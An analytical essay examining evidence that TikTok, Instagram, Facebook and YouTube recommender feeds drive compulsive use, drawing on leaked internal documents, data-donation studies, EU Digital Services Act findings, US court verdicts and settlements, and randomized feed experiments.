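TikTok also relies less on friends than Instagram or Facebook do. The Washington Post collected six months of viewing records from more than 1,000 users, most of whom got about 90% of their videos from creators they didn't follow, according to YPulse's *Once TikTok's algorithm learns users' vibe* (2025). This may be why, in Bursztyn and colleagues' survey, fear of missing out kept far fewer reluctant users on TikTok than on Instagram. If something keeps the other reluctant users on TikTok, it is more likely to be the feed than their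 friends.

The 90% figure doesn't measure personalisation, since a list of the country's most popular videos would also come mostly from strangers. To measure personalisation, researchers have to compare a person's feed with that of an account without the person's history. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that combined users' histories with bot accounts to examine how TikTok balances known interests against new ones.

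### What the redactions failed to hide

In October 2024, after 14 attorneys general had investigated TikTok for more than two years, American states sued the company, accusing it of designing its app to addict young people. The states had agreed to keep TikTok's internal material confidential, so they blacked it out in their complaints. But Kentucky Public Radio found that it could read the hidden text in Kentucky's complaint by copying it and pasting it elsewhere. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that this revealed about 30 pages before a judge sealed the complaint.

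The pages are mostly the state's summaries of TikTok's studies and messages, with short quotations that its lawyers chose to help win the case. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, did not call the quotations false, but said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits and parental controls.

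The most repeated figure is 260 videos, the minimum a new user must watch in the first week to reach what TikTok's staff called the "habit moment", according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Kentucky's investigators went further and wrote that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. That is how long 260 videos take if each lasts 8 seconds and the person never pauses. At a more typical 30 seconds each, they take 2 hours and 10 minutes, or less than 20 minutes a day for a week.

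The number appeared in presentations about raising retention, so it probably marks the point after which new users tend to keep coming back. It doesn't measure addiction. Some of these users would have come back anyway, because they liked the app from the start and watched a lot of it for that reason. But the number shows that TikTok's staff studied how quickly people form the habit and saw this as useful for keeping them. Mike, the engineer who told Seaver about getting listeners hooked, was trying to do the same thing with less data.

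TikTok's own research found that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including increased anxiety and the loss of analytical skills, and that it interferes with sleep, schoolwork and time with loved ones. An internal document described minors as lacking the "executive function to control their screen time". A 2019 document said that on most measures of engagement, "the younger the user, the better the performance". One executive attributed children's viewing to the power of the algorithm and worried that they were missing out on things like "sleep, and eating, and moving around the room".

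After this, it would be hard for TikTok to argue that nobody there had thought about compulsive use, but this doesn't settle whether the app causes the harms. A correlation in an internal document has the same weaknesses as one in a journal, and outsiders can't check how the company's researchers arrived at it.

### A time limit worth a minute and a half

TikTok gave teenagers a tool that, by default, prompted them after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's test, their average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Adults in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut their use by 16% with stricter limits they chose themselves.

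The complaint's account of how TikTok approved the tool is more damaging than the tool's results. Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) reports that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, agreed to the tool only if its effect on TikTok's "core metrics" was minimal. Allyn and colleagues report that the company judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," a project manager wrote. An employee added in a chat that the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention. TikTok also showed people videos suggesting they take a break. An executive called these videos a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

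The small fall in average viewing time may have an innocent explanation, but it wouldn't explain why the executive would approve the tool only if it left the core metrics almost untouched. A reminder may help only the people who want one. If one teenager in twenty watched for 30 minutes less and the others ignored the prompt, the average would fall by only a minute and a half. Outsiders rarely see a company weigh retention against another aim, and here, if Kentucky's summary is fair, TikTok put retention first. This is better evidence of intent than a remark about habits, because TikTok made the decision with the test results in hand.

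TikTok had made design changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) attributes this to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained. The control group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide.

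A control group is a normal part of testing a change. The review shows that TikTok recognised repeated exposure as a risk and had a possible remedy, but it can't show that the remedy would have protected Nasca. If TikTok chose the group at random, though, it has experimental evidence on what repeated exposure does to people, which no outside researcher has.

### Records that users handed over

Researchers outside the company mostly depend on data donation, in which users download their own records and pass them on. A TikTok download lists each video the person watched and when they started it, along with their likes, searches and shares, according to *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023). It doesn't include how long they watched each video, so researchers infer this from the gap before the next one.

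The Washington Post used such records to track 800 Americans' daily use over five months. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours a day. *Analyzing TikTok Usage* (Pasricha, 2025) also reports that occasional users had the steepest increases.

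Part of that growth could be a statistical artefact. If a person counts as a light user because of an unusually quiet spell, their use will tend to rise afterwards whatever the feed does. The same effect should have reduced heavy users' viewing, but their use held steady. Selection bias is harder to dismiss, because someone who tried TikTok and deleted it is unlikely to donate months of records, so the sample favours people whose use lasted. The records also can't show whether the light users were glad of the extra 39 minutes.

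Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, tried to fill that gap by asking people about their use as well as logging it. They surveyed 1,590 TikTok users in the United States, Britain and Europe with questions adapted from the Bergen scale. They classed 27% of respondents, and 39% of those aged 18 to 24, as "highly likely addicted". These rates are high partly because the researchers used the scale's liberal threshold and added 78 people who missed it but called themselves addicted. The comparison between groups is more useful than the rates, and is based on 107 people who donated at least 90 days of viewing records.

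| Average per user | Less likely addicted | Moderately likely | Highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 50 min | 1 h 2 min | 1 h 27 min |
| Length of a session | 8.1 min | 7.9 min | 8.6 min |
| Time between sessions | about 9 hours | 4–5 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Share of viewing between 6 am and 6 pm | 51% | 50% | 44% |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |

The group with the most symptoms watched for 37 minutes a day more than the group with the fewest, but its sessions were no longer to any statistically clear degree. The difference came from opening the app more often. That is not what the comparison with Schüll's gamblers would lead one to expect, since a trance should show up as long sessions. It looks more like a habit that boredom or a notification sets off many times a day. (The researchers counted a gap of about three minutes as the end of a session, so someone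 who looked up to talk to a friend may have been logged as leaving and coming back.)

Yang and colleagues then trained software to pick out the highly likely addicted group from viewing data alone. It found fewer than half of them, and a third of the people it flagged belonged to other groups. TikTok has richer data and might do better. Still, the result supports the company's argument that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of TikTok's position on a planned EU consumer law, reports that argument and the company's view that the science of digital addiction is unsettled.

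### How quickly a feed narrows

A rabbit hole is a series of increasingly similar or extreme items that a system recommends in response to earlier viewing. TikTok's staff used test accounts to look for them. One employee followed several accounts devoted to pain and sadness and wrote that it took 20 minutes to "drop into 'negative' filter bubble". The videos lowered the employee's mood, even though life was otherwise going well. Another internal document gave the time as 30 minutes of use in one sitting.

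Outside tests give a wider range of results. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), Lisa Dittmer draws on Amnesty International's research and reports that in some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) found a much smaller average shift. Its test accounts searched for mental health content, then engaged with such videos, watched passively or avoided the subject. Accounts that engaged got 2.3 percentage points more mental health videos than those that watched passively, and 2.1 points more about emotional distress. Accounts that avoided the subject got only 0.9 points fewer mental health videos, so a single search kept affecting the feed even when the account showed no further interest.

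These results can all be right. An employee who deliberately follows several bleak accounts gives the system far stronger signals than a test account that makes one search. An average shift of two points can also hide a few accounts whose feeds changed completely. Scripted test accounts can't show how a person would react to the feed, who might become sadder and watch more.

Viewing records from real users suggest that most feeds do not keep narrowing. Masood and colleagues used software that analyses video content to sort 2.65 million donated views by subject. On a given day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but those topics changed often. Recommendations became more individual over the months without settling on one interest. The researchers also watched 68 people use their own feeds and found that recommendations did not reflect what users had just done, contrary to the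 popular belief that a like changes the next few videos. Users enjoyed changes of topic. A typical feed therefore repeats itself for a while and then moves on, though the repetitive period could still harm someone who is already unwell.

### The EU's first finding: addictive design

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 34 of the act requires very large platforms to diligently assess the risks their design creates, including how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. To establish a breach of either article, the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a serious risk badly or did too little about it, but doesn't have to prove that the platform made any particular person ill.

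The first finding about compulsive use came on 6 February 2026 and concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that by constantly "rewarding" people with new content, these features put the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. On Article 34, the Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. On Article 35, it objects that people can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls take time and skill to set up.

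The claim about the brain goes further than the experiments on unpredictable rewards support. The choice of warning signs has better support, since Yang and colleagues' most affected group opened the app more often and did more of its viewing in the evening and at night. Kentucky's documents also fit the criticism of the time tools, since one would expect a drop as small as a minute and a half from a prompt that is easy to dismiss.

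The Commission was less careful with its statistics. In its *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that TikTok reached 170 million people in the EU and that most were children. Most of them can't be children, because only about 80 million people in the EU are under 18. He also said, without giving a source, that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app.

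The DSA also leaves room for argument. Its preamble lists behavioural addiction among the risks to assess, but the law doesn't define addictive design, as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) points out. Separate guidelines on protecting minors are more specific. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), they warn against endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications timed to win minors back, and encourage platforms to extend these protections to all users.

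The Commission wants TikTok to adapt its recommender, disable infinite scroll over time, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them by every means available.

### The second finding: the For You feed

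On 6 November 2026 the European Commission turned to the ranking itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action against engagement-based ranking before.

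According to Martin, investigators examined about 20,000 videos with advice from mental health specialists and system designers. They deliberately chose material that was legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. They argue that one such video is harmless but hundreds in a row may not be, so they fault the sequence rather than any single video. This partly answers Masnick's objection that design can't be separated from content, because the Commission isn't asking TikTok to remove the videos. But a rule against showing too many of them would still require someone to decide which subjects are risky.

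TikTok had already described the risk in its 2025 risk assessment, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. The assessment uses the term "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even when every video is within the rules. TikTok's main remedy is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support its claim that the remaining risk is only medium, the company cites removals of videos that broke its rules. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, removals don't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

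The Commission thinks dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission also found that pressing "not interested" may not change what people see, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time. If so, Daniela, the Costa Rican student who got rid of dance videos by swiping past them quickly, had found a better method than the button. Her method works less well for someone who wants to stop seeing weight-loss videos but can't help watching them.

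The Commission has published its conclusions but not the data behind them, and officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can inspect the file, but everyone else has to rely largely on the Commission's account of the 20,000 videos for now. The finding is therefore weaker public evidence of effect than the donated records, even though investigators had access to internal documents that academics lack.

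### The changes sought, and where the case stands

*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to give more weight to people's explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, and make its controls easier to reach. The Commission also wants regular tests of the algorithm.

Dropping viewing time would remove a term from the formula in TikTok's leaked 2021 document and deprive the system of its most plentiful signal. The users who donated their data to Yang and colleagues liked, shared or saved only 8–9% of the videos they watched, so the system would have much less data for choosing videos. The feed might also become duller. Rabbit holes would still exist, because a person in distress can like sad videos as well as linger on them. But the system would no longer treat a moment of unwilling attention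 as a reason to show more of the same.

TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Both findings remain preliminary. In mid-November Dittmer wrote that the company still had to respond formally to the second finding. TikTok may reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides, according to IT-Online. Earlier cases have taken a year or more. Only the advertising transparency part of the investigation has closed, after TikTok settled it with binding commitments in December 2025.

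A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes that figure. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion if the Commission based the fine on the whole group.

In September 2026 TikTok settled a lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Teenagers in the state will get a two-hour daily limit, a ban on use between midnight and 6 am, and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. They will also be able to choose a feed without personalisation, but the settlement leaves the ranking of the ordinary feed largely unchanged. The two sides settled just before the trial was due to start, so no jury weighed the state's evidence.

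## Instagram, Facebook and YouTube: internal research, verdicts and settlement

In 2026 two American juries weighed the evidence against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and one of them also ruled against YouTube. The arguments in court were partly about what the companies had told their engineers to maximise. Those targets have changed more than once since 2012.

### From clicks to watch time

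Before 2012 YouTube mostly recommended videos that people were likely to click on. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a viewer who left after five seconds counted as much as one who stayed for ten minutes. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos it expected people to watch for longer. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of its recommendations, wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that the change immediately cut views by 20%.

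YouTube's managers then set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the figure at the time, and reached it in October 2016. *Measure What Matters* (2018), by the investor John Doerr, includes Goodrow's account of the campaign. Goodrow also describes how YouTube stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos. After three weeks the change had cut watch time by half a per cent, but the managers kept it despite the target, and watch time recovered within months.

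This is at most weak evidence against Seaver's claim that companies treat staying as satisfaction, because it is one case, the story comes from the company, and half a per cent was a fairly small sacrifice. It would count against the claim if companies did this regularly.

Ranking by watch time stopped rewarding videos that people click on and leave, but it still rewarded videos that people watch and then wish they hadn't, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate with potato chips. YouTube has since begun asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how other viewers would have answered. It hasn't published how heavily it weighs these predictions against watch time.

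### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook changed its target in January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. This fits his later testimony that the company had turned to measures other than time spent from about 2017.

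In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* described how the new target worked, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. On that scale, a holiday photo with 100 likes earns 100 points. A post about immigration with 10 likes and 20 long comments earns 610, even if most of the comments are insults. (The real system also adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.)

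Publishers and politicians noticed the change, and some European political parties told Facebook that they were posting more attacks because attacks now did better. The company's own data scientists wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Staff proposed removing the boost the system gave to posts it predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook removed it for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal account of a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to go further if doing so would noticeably reduce interactions.

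This is unusually direct evidence about ranking, because Facebook had changed a set of ranking weights. But it mainly concerns what people posted and shared, and it doesn't establish that anyone stayed on Facebook longer than they wanted to.

Meta's plans still included time spent on its apps. Jurors in Los Angeles saw Zuckerberg's emails from 2014 and 2015, and also a later document that had average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that such figures were goals and called them milestones for checking the company's progress. Milestones can still influence which changes managers approve, but the exhibit alone isn't enough to establish that these did.

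### Several figures for problematic use

In 2018 Facebook surveyed about 20,000 of its American users about problematic use and linked their answers to records of what they did on the site. Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis, who worked for the company, published the results in 2019 in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*. They counted users as having a problem if they said both that Facebook harmed their sleep, relationships, work or studies and that they lacked control over their use. They estimated that at most 3.1% of American users met this definition, which would be about 6 million people if Facebook had 200 million users in the country.

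In November 2025 lawyers for school districts and other plaintiffs filed a brief in federal court saying that another 55% of users in the same survey had a mild form of the problem, and that Facebook had left this figure out of the published paper. The lawyers call both groups addicted, which is a very broad use of the word, since a mild problem may amount to sometimes scrolling for longer than intended. But the paper would have given readers a fairer picture if it had included the number of people with mild problems.

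In internal research that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021, about one in eight Facebook users said they used social media compulsively in a way that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. Facebook replied that problematic use was not the same as addiction. As with the Bergen scale, the figure depends on the threshold for problematic use.

Unlike most surveys, the 2018 one also separated time on the feed from time on the rest of the site. People with a problem spent more time on Facebook, especially at night, and responded to more notifications. But they spent a smaller share of their time on the News Feed than other users, and a larger share looking at people's profiles. This is evidence against blaming the feed's ranking. The finding may not apply to Reels, Meta's short-video feed, which didn't exist in 2018 and relies much more on recommended videos from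 strangers.

### A week without Facebook

The November 2025 brief also describes Project Mercury, an experiment that Meta began in late 2019 with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. According to the brief, one employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about what they knew about cigarettes.

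Meta says the method was flawed. A spokesperson said that the work consisted of two one-week pilots, and that only people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving it.

This is a real weakness, because nobody can take a week off Facebook without knowing it, and people who expect to feel better may report that they do. But the pilots would show the same pattern if these people were right and Facebook harmed them but not others, and they can't separate the two explanations. That would have been a better reason to run a stronger study than to keep the results private. The far larger experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran before the 2020 election found a small average improvement in mood, so the pilots' basic result is plausible. Neither that experiment nor the pilots can separate the effect of the feed from that of the rest of Facebook.

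### The verdict in Los Angeles

Kaley, the plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, started watching YouTube at 6 and using Instagram at 9. She said her addiction to them worsened her mental health. Her lawyers argued that the products were defective in the way a car can be, because features such as autoplay led people to use them longer and less intentionally. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were also defendants but settled before the trial began (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

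On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found for Kaley. According to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*, it found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms and had failed to warn that the platforms could be dangerous for children. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended a further $3 million to punish the companies. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

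After hearing both sides and seeing internal documents, the jury found it more likely than not that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. None of the surveys can show that much about an individual. But the jury ruled on each product as a whole, and didn't decide whether Kaley would have been unharmed if Instagram had kept its notifications and like counts but shown posts in chronological order. The second ground, failure to warn, doesn't depend on ranking, because a company can be at fault for not mentioning a risk whatever causes it.

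Section 230 also made it harder to base the case on the recommender, because it protects publishing, and choosing which posts to show is close to publishing them. In the parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in November 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement, but she allowed other claims to go ahead. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to concentrate on features such as autoplay, even if they think ranking does more harm.

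The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused both companies a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later. The appeals are pending, so a higher court could still overturn the verdict. It may also consider free-speech objections such as Masnick's more fully.

### Two sums from one case in New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe children were on its services. Much of the evidence concerned adults who used those services to find and exploit children.

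A judge then heard the rest of the case without a jury. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), the judge said Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million and change its apps. This brought the total to roughly $942 million (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data privacy case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That case has no bearing on compulsive use, and the jury's $375 million award has little. Ranking is relevant to exploitation, because a recommender can put an adult in touch with a child by suggesting accounts to follow, but a finding that Meta misled parents about predators isn't evidence that its feed holds people against their will. The judge's finding about mental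 health comes closer to being evidence of that.

### The settlement with the states

The largest case reached a jury in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, of misleading families about the risks, and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the trial was expected to last through October, but the two sides settled on 26 August, the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified.

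Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, and it took effect on 27 August. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Texas made its own deal for about $1 billion. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida's attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts" (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*).

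Reports put the total cost of the settlement at $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in the agreement. Over ten years, Meta will pay a guaranteed $11.66 billion, plus $5.02 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. Legal costs and a settlement of the older Cambridge Analytica claims bring the maximum to $17.2 billion. The usual figure of $18 billion includes the Texas deal, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The guaranteed payments average about $1.17 billion a year, which Meta earns from advertising in less than two days, based on its ad revenue of $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

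The changes Meta agreed to make for users under 18 matter more here than the money. Two of the restrictions become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all take on equivalent obligations.

| | At first | If all three rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour per app, and 2 hours across both |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Duration of these two restrictions | 5 years | 10 years |

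Only a parent can loosen either restriction. Meta will also hide the number of likes by default and mute most notifications during school hours. Teenagers will see a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use and stronger interruptions after 60 and 90 minutes in a day.

Messages don't count towards the two hours, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes. Exempting long videos makes some sense if short ones are the problem, because the recommender picks the next video far less often when each one is long. Meta also has to look for second accounts held by the same person, so that teenagers can't get another two hours by opening one.

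The limits depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. In the first year, the agreement lets a commercial age check misclassify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and up to 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. Those teenagers would keep the adult version of the apps.

### What the settlement does to the feed

Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow as their default. Meta must offer this choice within ten days of identifying a new teenager's account, and then every 90 days unless the user turns the reminders off. Meta may not preselect either option. Parents who supervise an account can choose the chronological feed, and the teenager then needs their permission to switch back. Similar rules apply to autoplay, including an off switch that parents can lock.

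The feed will still rank posts by default, and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) mentions no change to the ranking formula. Neither Meta's list of changes nor the one in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) includes an end to infinite scroll. The main restrictions apply to hours of use and leave the feed itself much as it was. The European Commission, by contrast, wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose its recommendations.

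Most of the changes were not yet due at the start of December 2026. Meta has until late December to introduce the chronological option and the interruptions, and about six months under the agreement to make most other product changes. An independent auditor will receive data on how the interruptions affect teenagers who average more than 60 or 90 minutes a day. If the states publish this data, it could show whether heavy users respond to prompts, which the 1.4% average in TikTok's test could not. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants people to judge the settlement by whether it measurably reduces harm.

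Ingram is right that the settlement proves little about what Meta did. The company denies the allegations, and plaintiffs in other cases generally can't use the agreement as evidence.

The documents behind the case are better evidence than the payment. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, points out that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications. The settlement ended the trial early, and with it the cross-examination in which Meta's witnesses would have had to explain those documents. But thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school-district case in May 2026, and the next, from Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the companies.

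### Will the rivals follow?

YouTube has refused to join Meta's settlement on teen harms. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in September that YouTube already lets parents set time limits and would keep investing in its own safety measures (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*).

TikTok has only partly followed Meta, through its September settlement with Alabama. The agreement uses some of Meta's wording, but Keller considers TikTok's commitments weak by comparison, and they apply only in Alabama. TikTok's payment to the state is again in two parts, $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok.

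Meta's stricter limits would take effect only if all three rivals signed binding agreements, adopted equivalent limits voluntarily under independent audit, or had to adopt them by law. The extra $5 billion would also depend on the most profitable rivals owing the states comparable sums. Keller knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. Lawfare objects that the government is using pressure to get limits on speech that it could not impose directly.

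Limiting every app at once would keep teenagers from switching to another one, and would ease the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. That is a better argument for the arrangement than Meta's wish to see its competitors pay. Congress could impose such limits without anyone's consent. In November nearly every state attorney general urged it to pass further protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

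### The European findings on Meta

On 10 July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached the Digital Services Act. Its announcement cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalized recommender systems" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). The Commission says Meta did not adequately assess how these features affect users' physical and mental wellbeing, including that of minors and vulnerable adults. It also repeats the claim about the brain's "autopilot" that it made about TikTok.

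According to a separate preliminary finding from 29 April, Meta has failed to keep children under 13 off the two services. That finding concerns age checks, which could also fail on an app with no recommender.

The July finding addresses the recommender more openly than either the Los Angeles verdict or the American settlement. As in TikTok's case, the Commission doesn't have to trace an injury to a particular feature, so the finding can't establish that Meta's ranking makes people use the apps compulsively. Unlike the November finding on TikTok, it treats the recommender as only one of four features.

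Meta can contest the findings before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is again 6% of turnover, which would exceed $14 billion if Meta's advertising revenue continued for a year at its spring 2026 rate. That is more than the guaranteed part of the American settlement. The Commission could also order Meta to change the feed for adults.

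## What happens when the ranking, autoplay or limits are changed

The European Commission wants TikTok to stop choosing videos by viewing time, and Meta has agreed to offer teenagers a chronological feed. Randomized experiments on millions of people's feeds already provide some evidence of what such changes do. In most of these experiments, researchers measured time spent or other kinds of engagement, and in some they also asked people how they liked the result. Very few of the experiments measured compulsive use. A fall in time spent doesn't by itself show whether people escaped unwanted scrolling or lost something they enjoyed.

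### Feeds without prediction

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these people spent substantially less time on both services and were less active there. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares several such experiments and reports that drastic changes, such as a chronological feed or leaving Facebook altogether, reduced use and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that engagement rose when X users moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023.

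Changing the order of posts also changes what people see. The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although Facebook's had less uncivil content. Some people may have left earlier because they disliked the extra politics rather than because the feed no longer predicted their tastes.

A chronological feed also leaves out strangers' posts, which would matter much more on TikTok than it did on Facebook in 2020. Someone who follows few accounts might run out of videos in minutes. Viewing might then fall sharply because there was little left to watch, so the fall wouldn't measure how much the ranking adds.

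An experiment in India avoided this problem by keeping posts from strangers in the feed but removing the personalisation. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with TipTop, the paper's name for an app similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. From February 2023 until the end of the year, about 2 million randomly chosen users got posts not matched to their tastes, while 6 million others kept the usual feed. TipTop normally describes each person's tastes with a list of numbers and uses it to pick posts. For the 2 million users, its engineers replaced these numbers with random ones close to the average user's.

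Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. In the first month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time on the app, or about four and a half hours instead of seven. They viewed only 14% fewer posts, so they seem to have spent less time on each one. They also logged in less often and were more likely to leave the app for good.

This is strong evidence that personalisation causes a good deal of use. The participants hadn't volunteered for a study and didn't know they were in one, so they had no reason to behave differently. But the 35% fall was measured over one month on one app, which the average user spent less than 15 minutes a day on. Over a longer period, the fall might have grown as old habits wore off, or shrunk as people found other ways to get what they liked.

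The experiment also doesn't show that people spent 35% less time on feeds in general. Users who had seen the most abusive posts before the experiment cut their viewing by 23%, more than any other group, but in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms, which still had personalised feeds. If every app lost personalisation at once, people would have fewer attractive alternatives, and their total time on feeds might fall by more than this experiment suggests.

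Users left when personalisation was removed, and Kalra concludes from this that they value it. But people can spend time on a feed without valuing it. When registering the experiment, Kalra planned to measure wellbeing and how much people would pay for a personalised feed (*Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, 2023). Either would be better evidence of value than time spent.

### Better recommendations and more viewing

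Netflix tested improvements to its recommender in a 60-day experiment with 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. The experiment is described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all of whom were Netflix employees. One group kept the recommender as it was on the first day, while the other got every improvement the company released during the test. The improvements increased total viewing and made people rely more on recommendations, mainly by replacing some of the biggest hits with moderately popular titles that suited each viewer better.

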